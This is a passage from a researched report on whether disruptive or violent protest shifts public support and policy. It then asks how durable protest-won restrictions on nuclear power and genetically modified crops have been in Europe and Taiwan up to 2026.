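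Greenham had none of these advantages. The British government owned the site and was responsible for the policy, no council could veto the missiles, and there were no shoppers or investors to scare off. Military competition also makes restraint riskier. New York lost some gas revenue by banning fracking, but the ban did not make any rival more dangerous. A country that gives up a weapon has to consider what its adversary will do, and politicians who favour restraint have to answer the charge that they are helping the enemy. The Freeze campaign met this objection by asking both sides to stop together, but its success then depended on the Soviet government, which American voters could not remove.

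Protest has still limited military technology where the competition was weaker. Sweden could have built nuclear weapons by the late 1950s but gave up the idea in 1968. Harrison notes that a small arsenal would have provided little deterrence, competed with the welfare state for money and threatened to split the ruling Social Democrats, so the case against which opponents protested was already weak. In Kazakhstan, a movement led by the poet Olzhas Suleimenov got the Soviet authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests scheduled for 1989. The test site closed two years later, as the Soviet state was collapsing.

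Geoengineering may be moving in the opposite direction. Lazard (2026) argues in *Planetary Power* that governments and companies increasingly pursue it for a strategic edge. An open letter deterred a launch company from helping a university, but a defence ministry worried about a rival's programme would have much more reason to go ahead.

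## How do disruption and violence affect public support and moderate allies?

Denmark's prime minister stopped planning for nuclear power after he saw hostile polls, so a tactic that changes public opinion can determine what happens to a technology. Historical cases rarely show which tactics change opinion, because marches, blockades and attacks usually happened during the same period and pollsters seldom asked the same question before and after. Researchers have therefore used experiments, surveys timed around a single protest, and election results from places near and far from unrest. Most of this work concerns civil rights and climate change rather than a particular technology.

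Researchers disagree partly because they measure three different outcomes. A road blockade can make people dislike the protesters, make them less willing to support the cause, or change policy, and any one of these can happen without the other two.

### Experiments on extreme protest

In *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) ran six experiments comparing people's reactions to milder and more extreme protests. They counted a protest as extreme if people saw it as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both, which includes nonviolent disruption as well as property destruction and violence. The protesters included animal rights campaigners and opponents of abortion and of Donald Trump. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to Psyciencia.

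Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Activist's Dilemma* reports that in all six of its experiments, participants supported a movement less when it used more extreme tactics. In five, they also became less supportive of its central cause. Participants' own politics made little difference. Conservatives became less supportive of anti-abortion activists who blocked the entrance to a clinic, and liberals reacted the same way to protesters who stopped carloads of Trump supporters from reaching a campaign event.

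According to Feinberg and colleagues, observers think the action immoral, so they feel less emotional connection to the protesters, which leads them to identify with the protesters less and then support them less. The experiments varied only the tactics, so they are better evidence for the drop in support than for the order of these steps.

Feinberg and colleagues surveyed 121 activists. All but seven were at least somewhat willing to take extreme action, and they tended to believe that it would win popular support rather than lose it.

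James Ozden, who founded Social Change Lab, objects that the experiments in *Feinberg et al., 2020* give every protest the same audience, when throwing soup at a painting gets far more coverage than a march. A radical action could therefore win more support in total even if it wins less from each person who hears about it. But this works only if the average person who hears about it becomes more supportive. If they become less supportive, wider coverage does more damage. Testing this requires comparing extreme protest with no protest at all, not just with moderate protest.

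A meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues (2021), one of four reviews that *Do Protests Work* discusses, pools experiments in which people read news articles about real or invented protests. Nonviolent protest raised support for the cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect. The estimate for violent protest was −0.04 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.12, so violence could slightly reduce support, slightly increase it or have no effect. If the true effect is near zero, extra coverage of violence would change support very little.

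### Votes after civil rights protests

Election results can show how voters responded to protests they saw in person or in the news, rather than in the artificial setting of an experiment. *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) compares the timing and location of Black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s and early 1970s with news coverage, speeches in Congress, polls and county votes.

Wasow argues that disruption can get a powerless group into the news, and that the group's tactics then influence how journalists tell the story. Newspapers tended to write about civil rights when police or white vigilantes attacked nonviolent protesters, and about crime and public order when protesters started the violence. Civil rights organisers planned for news coverage, often marching in the morning so that film could reach New York in time for the evening news.

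Public concern changed with the protests. The share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5 percent in December 1962 to 48 percent by mid-1963, a year of large nonviolent protests. In August 1967, weeks after deadly riots in Newark and Detroit, about 41 percent named crime and disorder.

According to PoliSciData, Wasow found that Democratic presidential candidates' vote share was 1.6 to 2.5 percent higher in counties near nonviolent protests. Violent protests had the opposite effect, and he estimates that in 1968 they moved 1.5 to 7.9 percent of white voters towards the Republicans, which may have been enough to elect Richard Nixon.

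Riots did not happen at random, so counties that had them might have voted differently anyway. Wasow therefore compared wet and dry places. Rain keeps people off the streets whatever their politics, so this comparison can isolate the effect of rioting. However, neighbouring counties share politics as well as weather, which weakens the method. The highest estimate is also five times the lowest. This makes the study more convincing about the direction of the effect than about its size, and less convincing still about who would have won the election without the riots.

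Wasow's nonviolent category also includes a good deal of disruption, such as sit-ins and illegal marches. He compares protesters who started violence with those who did not, while Feinberg and colleagues drew the line differently. Together, the two studies suggest that disruption is most likely to win sympathy when the other side responds with obvious brutality, which few opponents of nuclear reactors or genetically modified crops could count on.

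### The Los Angeles riot of 1992

In April 1992 a jury acquitted four white police officers whom a bystander had filmed beating Rodney King, a Black motorist. The riot that followed in Los Angeles killed 54 people and caused more than a billion dollars of damage. About a month later, the city voted in a long-scheduled primary election.

Enos, Kaufman and Sands used that coincidence to compare votes on education spending in June 1990 and June 1992 in the part of the county within about 30 kilometres of the riot's starting point. They looked separately at spending on public schools, which many voters linked to the needs of Black neighbourhoods, and on universities, which few linked to those needs. Support shifted towards the schools. If voters had simply become more generous about education, support for both should have risen equally.

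The Monkey Cage's *Will the violent yellow vest protests backfire* (2018) reports that support increased most among voters closest to the Los Angeles riot and did not increase among voters in the rest of California. It attributes much of the change to new voters. Unprecedented numbers of people in Los Angeles, especially Black residents, registered after the riot, most of them as Democrats.

This is good evidence that a riot need not turn local voters against the rioters' cause. It is weaker evidence that violence helped, because the beating, the acquittal, the news coverage and politicians' promises could also have influenced voters. Enos, Kaufman and Sands reply that the whole state watched the trial on television, but voting changed only near the riot. But people in Los Angeles had the most reason to be angry about their own police, so a peaceful protest against the verdict might have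 brought out many of the same voters.

Wasow measured how white voters across the country chose a president, while Enos, Kaufman and Sands measured how people near a riot voted on school funding, so the two studies don't contradict each other. A riot can mobilise neighbours who share the grievance and alarm people who live further away. *How urban riots influence political behavior* makes a similar argument about the 2011 London riots, that unrest can make a wider public aware of the problems minorities face and bring sympathetic voters to the polls. Enos warned in the Stanford Social Innovation Review against applying lessons from the 1960s to the present, because racial politics have changed and the riots of that time were far more destructive.

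R Street Institute's *When Protest Works and When It Backfires* cites research showing that support for 15-M, a mass movement against austerity and corruption in Spain, dropped from 65 to 53 percent when protests turned violent. Most people already liked the movement, so it had many casual supporters to lose.

Wasow's result is more relevant to technology campaigns, which rarely resemble the Los Angeles riots. The rioters there came from neighbourhoods where many people shared their anger, and the voters who responded lived nearby. An arson attack on a laboratory usually has no such community behind it. Most rules on crops, drugs and reactors are also set by national officials, who answer to voters across the country.

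### Why campaigns against governments are a poor guide

The best-known case for nonviolence comes from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, drive out an occupier or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. Chenoweth and Stephan argue that nonviolent campaigns are easier to join, so they grow larger and win over some of the soldiers, officials and business leaders a regime depends on.

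Critics have questioned how the two researchers built their data. The researchers took violent campaigns mainly from lists of wars and insurgencies, which usually include only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths. They took nonviolent campaigns from histories and specialists. A peaceful movement that police crushed in its first month may have left little record, which would inflate the nonviolent success rate. Small armed groups that failed early are missing too, so the overall bias is uncertain.

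A more serious objection is that Chenoweth and Stephan classified each campaign by its main method, so a campaign could count as nonviolent even if some participants rioted. They count the Iranian revolution of 1977–1979 as nonviolent, although crowds burned banks and cinemas and armed rebels fought loyal troops in its last days. The figures therefore show that mostly unarmed movements did better than armed rebellions, but not how much property destruction on the fringes of a peaceful movement helps or hurts.

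People may also take up arms where peaceful protest is least likely to succeed. Chenoweth and Stephan controlled for how democratic and powerful each state was, but movements choose tactics using local knowledge that these measures leave out.

Even if the coding were perfect, the comparison would be weak evidence about regulation. A dictator falls when soldiers refuse to shoot and civil servants stay at home, but a ministry that licenses reactors can keep working through a large protest. Opponents of a technology in a democracy can also use courts, elections and consumer pressure, which a movement against a dictatorship usually can't. They can win part of what they want, such as a moratorium or the cancellation of one site, while a campaign to remove a government mostly succeeds or fails. Violence in these data means armed conflict, which is much more severe than trampling maize or burning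 a building.

Chenoweth's popular "3.5 percent rule" has the same limits. According to the rule, governments have almost never survived a campaign in which at least 3.5 percent of the population took part at its peak. The march against nuclear missiles in The Hague in October 1983 drew nearly 4 percent of the Dutch population and helped to win a postponement but not a refusal.

Chenoweth and Stephan's point that violence puts off people who would otherwise take part applies better to protests over technology. The anti-nuclear committees found this at Lemóniz, and so did the French movement after Creys-Malville, though less clearly.

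### Do radicals help moderates?

A movement's radical wing may affect its moderate wing even if the public dislikes the radicals. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect. It is positive if the radicals make moderates look reasonable by comparison, and negative if the public blames the moderates for what the radicals do.

Herbert Haines introduced the term "radical flank effect" after studying donations to seven American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970 (Waging Nonviolence, 2022). He found that as radical groups became more active, white donors gave more to moderate ones. But it is hard to tell from a movement's history which change caused the other. Activists may turn radical because a moderate group is already attracting the money and attention.

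Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, avoided that problem with two experiments on 2,772 people. Participants read about one activist group, then about a second, moderate group whose description was the same for everyone. The first group's demands and tactics could each be moderate or radical. In the climate experiment, the moderate demand was to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years, and the radical one was to end all fossil fuel use within a year. The moderate tactics were marches and teach-ins, and the radical ones were damaging fossil fuel companies' property and throwing stones and bottles at employees' cars.

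In experiments by Simpson and colleagues, radical tactics raised support for the moderate group. Average support rose from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate experiment and from 5.01 to 5.25, on a shorter scale, in the animal rights experiment. Both gains were about a seventh of a standard deviation. Radical demands had no significant effect on support for the moderates. The researchers suggest that the public pays more attention to what activists do than to what they demand.

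The radical groups lost support. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics cut support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times as large as the moderate group's gain. Neither experiment found any change in support for the wider cause, such as willingness to eat less meat or approval of climate policies.

Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favours a positive result, because participants read about the two groups one after the other. In real disputes, people may hear about the moderates weeks later, when all they remember is that activists threw stones. A movement's opponents also have reason to treat the two groups as one. Each experiment also combined several radical tactics. The animal rights group blocked traffic, threw animal blood over streets and, in some cases, advocated violence against farmers, so the results can't show which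 of these helped the moderates.

Other experiments have found a weaker pattern. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues had 485 people read fake newspaper articles about a British campaign for sustainable university catering, and 455 people read fake articles about an American campaign against fracking. A radical wing raised support for the moderates in the British study, but in the American one it only lowered support for the radicals. People who already sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the choice of tactics.

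### The motorway blockade

In November 2022, members of Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, spent a week climbing gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, to stop traffic. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance, so it could test the effects of disruption outside the laboratory. It commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey a nationally representative sample just before the blockade and the same people again just after, and 1,415 answered both times.

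Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate* reports that the share of people who supported Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew most tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, but their support for climate policies, if anything, tended to fall slightly.

The main rival explanation is COP27, the United Nations climate conference, which took place from 6 to 18 November and kept climate change in the news. Social Change Lab credits the conference for a general rise in support for climate policies between the two surveys. Its figures suggest that the conference, or something else, also explains most of the gain in support for Friends of the Earth. Awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each extra point of awareness was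 associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. Greater awareness would therefore account for about 0.02 points of the 0.06-point rise, or roughly a third. This assumes that awareness caused the support, but people who followed the news closely may have gained both.

Such effects can be brief in newspapers. In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate how favourable 2,376 articles and 225,121 reader comments from eight German news outlets were to Fridays for Future, the school strike movement. They then compared what followed coverage of that group with what followed coverage of Last Generation, whose members glued themselves to roads.

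In the short term, press coverage of Fridays for Future was more favourable after ten extra articles about the radical group Last Generation than after ten extra articles about Fridays for Future itself, with 20 percent higher odds of a more favourable article. This was mainly because the press grew less favourable to Fridays for Future the more it covered the group, which Mayrhofer and colleagues interpret as fatigue, rather than because coverage of Last Generation improved Fridays for Future's standing.

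After ten more articles about Last Generation, the odds of a more favourable comment about Fridays for Future rose by 7 percent at left-leaning outlets and fell by 5 percent at right-leaning ones. There was no lasting gain. At left-leaning outlets, support for Fridays for Future grew half as fast with coverage of Last Generation as with coverage of Fridays for Future itself. People who comment on news sites are unusually engaged, so these figures probably exaggerate how divided the public was.

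### Disliking the protesters, backing the cause

A German experiment shows most clearly that people can turn against protesters without turning against their cause. In June 2023, Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025, *Worth the Risk*) asked 1,698 people to read a realistic news report about a climate protest beside the transport ministry in Berlin. The protesters stood in the park next to the ministry in one version, blocked the street in another, and in a third blocked the street and had an angry driver use force against them. The place, group and demands stayed the same, so any difference in responses to the first two versions should reflect the blockade.

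On a scale from 1 to 11, average support for the protesters' action was 8.0 for the rally in the park, 5.9 for the blockade and 5.6 for the blockade with the angry driver. Support for the protesters' demands, feelings about Fridays for Future and other climate activists, and the parties people said they might vote for were almost the same in all three versions.

Joly and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media and a mailing list, and the sample leaned male and left-wing. But centre-right and right-wing voters, and regular drivers, reacted much like the rest. A larger problem is that Last Generation had been blocking German roads for more than a year. Of those who read about the rally in the park, 23 percent later recalled that the protesters had blocked a street. Many participants had probably made up their minds long before the experiment. The study is therefore good evidence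 that one more blockade by a well-known movement does its cause little harm, but weaker evidence about the first blockade over an unfamiliar issue.

Other studies also suggest that people can dislike disruptive tactics and still support the cause. Nylund and colleagues tested how 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain reacted to a peaceful rally and to activists who blockaded property and spray-painted it. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), the extreme tactics could alienate people from the activists, but the team found no sign of lower support for the climate movement or climate action. *By Any Means Necessary* (2024), by Zoe Walker and Leann Mclaren, examined reactions to protests after a police killing. In PsyPost's *New study reveals how protest tactics impact public support*, Walker said that people can reject protesters'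 tactics and still support their goals, and that white Americans thought more disruptive Black Lives Matter protesters were more politically effective.

The table compares the main studies that measured more than one of these reactions.

| Study | Sample | Tactic tested | Support for the protesters | Support for the cause | Support for moderates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and colleagues | 3,399 people, six experiments | Various extreme actions | Fell | Fell in five of six | – |
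| Simpson and colleagues | 2,772 people, two experiments | Property damage, blockades, threats | Fell | No change | Rose slightly |
| Social Change Lab | 1,415 people in Britain, surveyed twice | Motorway blockade | – | No gain linked to the protest | Rose slightly |
| Joly and colleagues | 1,698 people in Germany | Road blockade | Fell | No change | No change |
| Nylund and colleagues | 689 people, two experiments | Blockade and spray paint | Fell | No change | – |

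The studies agree that disruptive tactics reduce support for protesters, but disagree about whether they also reduce support for the protesters' cause. A larger German experiment, with more than 11,000 respondents, supports Feinberg and colleagues. In that experiment, disruptive tactics reduced awareness of climate change as well as support for the protests.

Mayrhofer and colleagues offer a possible explanation for these mixed findings. Experiments that find harm have mostly used invented groups, so they measure first reactions. Studies of real groups more often find no harm or a small benefit, perhaps because people have grown used to the protests or made up their minds long ago. If this is right, extreme tactics are most likely to hurt a cause early on, when most people have no settled opinion about it and learn about it mainly from the protesters. But the researchers haven't tested this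 directly, and the large German experiment doesn't fit the explanation well, because its respondents already knew climate protest well.

### From public opinion to policy

A tactic can affect policy without changing public opinion. When researchers showed protest scenarios to American citizens, people in civic organisations and public officials, violent protests drew disapproval but also made policy responses more likely. But policy responses are not always concessions. After the riots of the 1960s, for example, spending on control increased.

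Just Stop Oil wanted the British government to stop licensing new oil and gas projects. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) examines three years of the group's press coverage, along with polls on the group and its demand. Only 16 percent of the public viewed the group favourably. The figure was 33 percent among Labour voters and 4 percent among Conservatives. Public concern about climate change stayed high throughout.

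In a survey of 250 people in July 2023, 83 percent had heard of the group, but only 17 people could say roughly what it wanted. Press coverage was often hostile, and almost a third of the *Daily Mail*'s articles about the group used the term "eco-zealots". The newspaper was kinder to people who sawed down the cameras that enforced a London charge on polluting vehicles, even though this was property destruction and not just disruption. Readers' opinions of a protest therefore depended partly on whether their newspaper liked the cause.

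Just Stop Oil probably helped make oil and gas licences a political issue. The number of articles mentioning them rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 that August, after a surge in coverage of the group. But public opinion shifted against a ban on new licences. More people supported a ban than opposed one in May 2023, and by July more people opposed it. By February 2025 opinion had returned to roughly where it started.

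Berglund and colleagues doubt that the group caused the swing, because few people knew its demand and the change came mostly from Conservative voters, whose government was arguing that Britain needed its own oil and gas. That is reasonable, but ministers also used the group in that argument. One called Labour, which opposed new licences, the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". An unpopular group can harm its cause in this way even if its blockades change no voter's mind.

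Any such harm was temporary. Labour won the 2024 election and kept its policy of banning new licences, and in March 2025 Just Stop Oil announced it had achieved its demand and would stop its disruptive protests. Berglund and colleagues say it is impossible to know whether any party would have taken a different position without the campaign. Labour's leaders had publicly called the group "pathetic", which suggests they did not adopt the ban to please it.

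Just Stop Oil's clearest negative effect was on the freedom to protest. The Conservative government cited it to justify new laws against disruptive protest, which the police then used mainly against the group. Support for tougher policing was already strong before the group appeared, so it was not the only cause of these laws. But its unpopularity seems to have made harsh punishment easier to defend. In 2023, only 29 percent of people favoured prison for nonviolent but disruptive protest in general, whereas in a 2024 survey a majority approved of the sentences Just Stop Oil's members had received.

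## Do restrictions won by protest last?

Labour's ban on new oil and gas licences is recent, and a later government could drop it. Restrictions on nuclear power and genetically modified crops are a better guide to how long such rules last, because opponents won them decades ago. Many held for a generation. But since 2025, lawmakers or voters in Belgium, Italy, Switzerland and Taiwan have chosen to relax limits on nuclear power, and European Union negotiators have agreed lighter rules for some gene-edited plants.

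| Place | Restriction | Later change | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Referendum against nuclear power, 1978 | Written into the constitution, 1999 | In force |
| Denmark | Parliament rules out nuclear power, 1985 | Government study of new reactor types from 2025 | In force |
| Germany | Phase-out law, 2002 | Weakened in 2010, restored in 2011 | No reactor running |
| Belgium | Phase-out law, 2003 | Repealed in 2025 | New reactors legal |
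| Italy | Referendums, 1987 and 2011 | Law for a return to nuclear power, 2026 | Detailed rules due, no reactor authorised |
| Switzerland | Ban on new reactors, 2017 referendum | Parliament votes to lift it, 2026 | Popular vote due in February 2027 |
| Taiwan | Closure of all reactors by 2025 | Referendum against the policy, 2026 | No reactor running, restart under review |
| European Union | National bans on growing modified crops | Deal on gene-edited plants, 2025 | Bans in force in most countries |

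### Germany's phase-out

In 1998 Germany's Greens, a party that grew partly out of the anti-nuclear movement, entered the national government with the Social Democrats. After negotiating with the power companies, the coalition passed a law in 2002 that banned new reactors and capped how much more electricity each existing one could produce, based on a total operating life of about 32 years. In autumn 2010, Angela Merkel's centre-right government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years, despite large demonstrations in Berlin.

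The extension lasted a few months. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Merkel suspended the extension within days and took the oldest reactors offline. On 27 March her party lost the state of Baden-Württemberg after almost six decades in power there, and the Greens went on to lead the new state government. In June parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022.

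The Fukushima accident explains when Germany acted, but not why it reacted so much more strongly than France or Britain. Germany already had a phase-out law to return to, an anti-nuclear movement that had marched the previous autumn, and a party ready to take votes from a government that hesitated. Harrison estimates that protest had a modest influence on the phase-out, which is consistent with the view that protest prepared the response and the accident triggered it.

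Germany's last three reactors were due to close just as Russia cut gas supplies to Europe. The government kept them running for only three and a half more months, until April 2023. By then, 59 percent of Germans thought the closure was wrong, according to a poll for the broadcaster ARD, so public support was no longer keeping the policy in place. The companies had spent a decade preparing to close the plants and showed no interest in reopening them afterwards. Merkel's party returned to power in May 2025, and its coalition agreement with the Social Democrats contained no plan to restart the reactors.

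### Taiwan's exit and its two referendums

Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) opposed nuclear power from its founding in 1986. According to the Global Taiwan Institute's *From “Nuclear-Free Homeland” to Pragmatic Pivot* (2026), it did so partly out of environmental commitment and partly to challenge the authoritarian Kuomintang (KMT), which had built the island's reactors.

Protest in Taiwan centred on an unfinished fourth nuclear plant. The DPP won the presidency in 2000 and cancelled the plant, then resumed construction within months under pressure from the KMT. The Fukushima disaster revived the movement, and about 200,000 people marched in March 2013. In April 2014 a former DPP chairman, Lin Yi-hsiung, went on hunger strike. Five days later several thousand people occupied streets in Taipei, and the KMT government announced a halt that afternoon. The order of events is consistent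 with disruption having caused the halt, especially as students had ended a 24-day occupation of parliament over a trade agreement earlier that month. Activists complained that construction could resume, but in 2019 the state power company, Taipower, said it could no longer finish the plant, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database.

The DPP returned to power in 2016 and passed a law to close the six working reactors by 2025. The law's opponents then benefited from a reform that anti-nuclear campaigners had demanded. Taiwan had required half of all voters to take part before a referendum counted. Lin's foundation organised hunger strikes for lower thresholds, and the legislature lowered them in December 2017. Eleven months later, the public voted under the new rules to abolish the phase-out clause. The government let the reactors' licences expire anyway. The last reactor, which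 supplied about 3 percent of Taiwan's electricity, went offline on 17 May 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan's pro-nuclear vote fails to hit turnout threshold*.

That August, 73.5 percent of voters supported restarting the plant, called Maanshan, if regulators found it safe. The proposal still failed because it got 4.34 million yes votes and needed about 5 million, a quarter of the electorate. Turnout was 29.53 percent, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Taiwan's nuclear referendum falls short*.

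The second referendum, on 28 November 2026, asked whether to abolish the "nuclear-free homeland" policy. It was held alongside local elections, which raised turnout to 62.79 percent, according to Joule Post's *Taiwan Nuclear Referendum 2026 Gives 7.43 Million Yes Votes* (2026). About 7.43 million people voted yes and 4.56 million no. The proposal passed, although the share in favour had dropped to 62 percent. In 2025, a turnout rule had kept the phase-out in place even though most voters did not support it.

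Taiwan's vote for a return to nuclear energy does not restart a reactor or remove the phase-out goal from existing law, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026). The cabinet says a restart depends on safety, a solution for nuclear waste and social consensus. ABC News' *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy* (2026) reported that the political scientist Wei-hao Huang told the Associated Press he had barely seen the question discussed during the campaign and thought the KMT had used it to bring out its voters.

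The DPP had already softened its position. President Lai Ching-te's government began considering restarts after he took office in 2024, and in March 2026 Taipower applied to reopen Maanshan. The regulator finished reviewing the plan that September, and the economics minister has said the plant could run as soon as 2028, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026).

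### Reversals in Europe

Belgium's parliament repealed its 2003 nuclear phase-out law in May 2025 by 102 votes to 8. The government that passed the law had included Greens, although the country's anti-nuclear movement was among the weakest in Kolb's comparison. The repeal came too late for much of the industry, as three of the country's seven reactors had already shut and two more closed later that year. The government had arranged to keep the other two running until 2035.

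Italian voters rejected nuclear power in 1987, after Chernobyl, and again in 2011, three months after Fukushima. On 23 September 2026 the Senate voted 81 to 51 to give final approval to a law for a return to nuclear power. The law gives the government 12 months to write rules on matters such as construction, waste and dismantling, but it does not permit a reactor or choose a site (Pagella Politica, *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato*, 2026).

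Swiss voters approved a ban on new reactors in 2017 as part of a wider energy law. In June 2026, parliament agreed to lift the ban, Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament reopens door to nuclear power* (2026) reported. Left-wing and centrist parties then collected more than 131,800 signatures to force a referendum, according to Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026). They needed 50,000, and the vote will take place in February 2027.

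Denmark has changed least. Its government began studying small modern reactors in 2025, but the ban remains. In December 2026 the country's independent economic advisers concluded that building nuclear plants would not pay now or in the future, as B.T.'s *Vismænd* (2026) reported.

### Modified crops after the moratorium

The EU's halt on new genetically modified crops ended, but planting hardly recovered. New rules on labelling and tracing took effect in April 2004, and the next month the Commission approved a modified sweetcorn for import on its own, after governments failed to agree. It has since approved dozens of crops for food and feed by the same route, but the only modified crop now grown in the EU is an insect-resistant maize, approved in 1998 and grown mostly in Spain. The German company BASF won approval for a modified potato in 2010, but withdrew it from Europe two years later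 because too few farmers and consumers wanted it.

In 2014 the EU came close to approving a second genetically modified maize for cultivation. Nineteen of the 28 governments opposed it but lacked the votes to block it under the weighted voting system. The Commission never issued the approval. The dispute helped bring about a compromise in 2015 that let each country ban cultivation for reasons such as land use, farm policy or economic effects, without proving a risk to health or nature. That year, seventeen countries used the new right for all or nearly all of their territory, and Belgium and the United Kingdom used it for some of their regions.

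The compromise made the restriction more durable by removing the legal weakness that had lost France two court cases. Strict governments also gave up the power they had used in 1999 to stop approvals for everyone, so Spain could continue to plant while its neighbours refused.

Gene editing, a newer technique, changes a plant's DNA at a chosen point, often without adding genes from another species. In 2018, in a case brought by France's Confédération Paysanne and other groups, the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited plants were legally genetically modified organisms. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and national governments agreed to exempt many of them from this status. A plant would qualify if it had no more than 20 changes, all of which could also have come about naturally or through conventional breeding. It would not need the risk assessment, and the seed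 would need a label but the food would not.

Supporters argue that such plants are no riskier than conventional ones, and that inspectors often could not tell them apart. Opponents reply that shoppers would lose the information that allowed them to refuse in the 1990s. Market pressure would indeed be much harder to apply, because supermarkets could not easily advertise the absence of something their suppliers need not declare.

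But the deal keeps older restrictions in place. Plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce known insecticides, the two types that campaigners fought in the 1990s, cannot use the exemption. Countries can also still ban the more heavily altered plants. The new rules apply only after two years, so the old law still covered gene-edited crops at the end of 2026. England has already gone further with a 2023 act that took many gene-edited plants out of its rules on modified crops.

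### What makes a restriction hard to reverse

Restrictions have lasted best where there was no plant to reopen. Denmark has no nuclear workforce, operator or town that depends on a reactor, so supporters of nuclear power must argue for creating an industry from nothing. Austria's 1978 referendum was almost a tie, yet its result has lasted longer than that of Italy's second referendum, in which about 94 percent of voters rejected new reactors. Austria's parliament made the result law within weeks and later made it a constitutional rule, and the country's finished plant never ran.

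Plant closures can also make a restriction last, once owners dismantle the plants and staff move on. Sweden lost skills even though some of its reactors kept running. Its voters backed a gradual phase-out in 1980, and parliament set 2010 as the end date but dropped the plan before most reactors had closed. Sweden once had its own reactor manufacturer, ASEA-Atom, but when the state utility Vattenfall chose a supplier for new reactors in June 2026, it picked Britain's Rolls-Royce. The state is taking a 60 percent stake in the project, according to Reuters' *Sweden has agreed first financing package for new nuclear reactors, PM says* (2026). Lost skills therefore make a return more expensive but don't prevent it if a government is willing to pay. The suppliers' decline had other causes too, since orders also dried up in countries without a phase-out.

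A party can defend a restriction after protests end, as Germany's Greens did, but it also has other priorities. In *The Legacy of Antinuclear Movements in the Inter-Disaster Period*, Ando argues that the alliance with the DPP was one reason Taiwan's movement won a phase-out while Japan's did not. He also reports that in 1996 the party's leaders in parliament quietly traded away a bill to scrap reactors under construction in return for other concessions, and that after the 2001 reversal many activists concluded they had to organise separately. Even so, the party's change of course under Lai left the phase-out without a firm defender in government.

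Referendums give a restriction legitimacy, but they protect it only as long as politicians are afraid to contradict voters or need their permission. Italy's parliament needed no new referendum to pass its law 15 years after the second one. The Swiss system protects opponents better, because they can force a national vote on any new federal law by collecting signatures. Referendums can also remove a restriction, as one did in Taiwan.

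### What undoes one

Higher energy prices change who pays for a restriction. In October 2026 Taiwan's main business groups demanded a faster nuclear restart after rising fuel prices had added more than NT$70 billion (US$2.15 billion) to Taipower's gas costs, according to *Taiwan industry seeks nuclear restart and utility relief amid energy costs boom* (Liu, 2026). Expensive gas also helped persuade Belgium to keep two reactors. Germany faced the same price shock but still closed its reactors, so prices alone do not decide whether a restriction lasts.

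Climate policy has weakened the environmental case against nuclear power. In the 1970s, environmentalists could oppose reactors without having to explain how they would replace coal to protect the climate. Now supporters of reactors can make an environmental case too. Sweden's government says it needs new reactors to reach net zero emissions by 2045, and Italy's makes a similar argument.

New demand for electricity adds to the pressure. The KMT linked its referendum to the needs of Taiwan's chip and artificial intelligence industries. *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (Zampano, 2026) reports that Italy's government expects demand to rise as homes and transport switch to electricity and companies build data centres. These forecasts come from supporters of nuclear power, and the reactors meant to meet the demand are years away.

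Supporters can also get around an earlier rejection by presenting the technology as new. Italy's law uses the term "sustainable" nuclear power, and the government prefers small modular reactors, which would be partly prefabricated in factories, to the large plants that voters rejected. The energy minister said that nuclear power "isn't a return to the past". The technical differences are real, both here and in gene editing, but the new category also lets politicians change the rules without telling earlier voters that they were wrong. A restriction on one technique is easier to avoid in this way than a restriction on a harm, such as radioactive waste, that the new version also produces.

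### Pauses and bans

A restriction's survival also depends on its supporters staying organised. Piazza and Perretti studied 237 American reactors that companies had planned since 1953, 108 of which the companies cancelled. They matched the reactors to 341 anti-nuclear protests that the *New York Times* reported between 1960 and 1995. They then compared 2,025 counties within 100 miles of a proposed reactor, controlling for earlier protest, income, politics and national trends.

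Each additional cancelled reactor nearby was associated with 27 percent more anti-nuclear protest in a county. Each completed reactor was associated with 14 percent less anti-nuclear protest and 2.3 percent more protest about other issues. Piazza and Perretti think campaigners who lose move on to other causes. By contrast, after opponents stopped a plant at Montague, Massachusetts, some of them helped found the Clamshell Alliance to oppose the Seabrook plant, and protests began at two neighbouring plants that had been running without controversy.

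The percentages apply to a small number of protests, and companies may have cancelled reactors where opposition was already growing. Piazza and Perretti reduced this problem by comparing each year's protests with cancellations up to the year before. Their main model could not control for each year separately, including the peak after Three Mile Island, but a simpler model that did so showed the same pattern.

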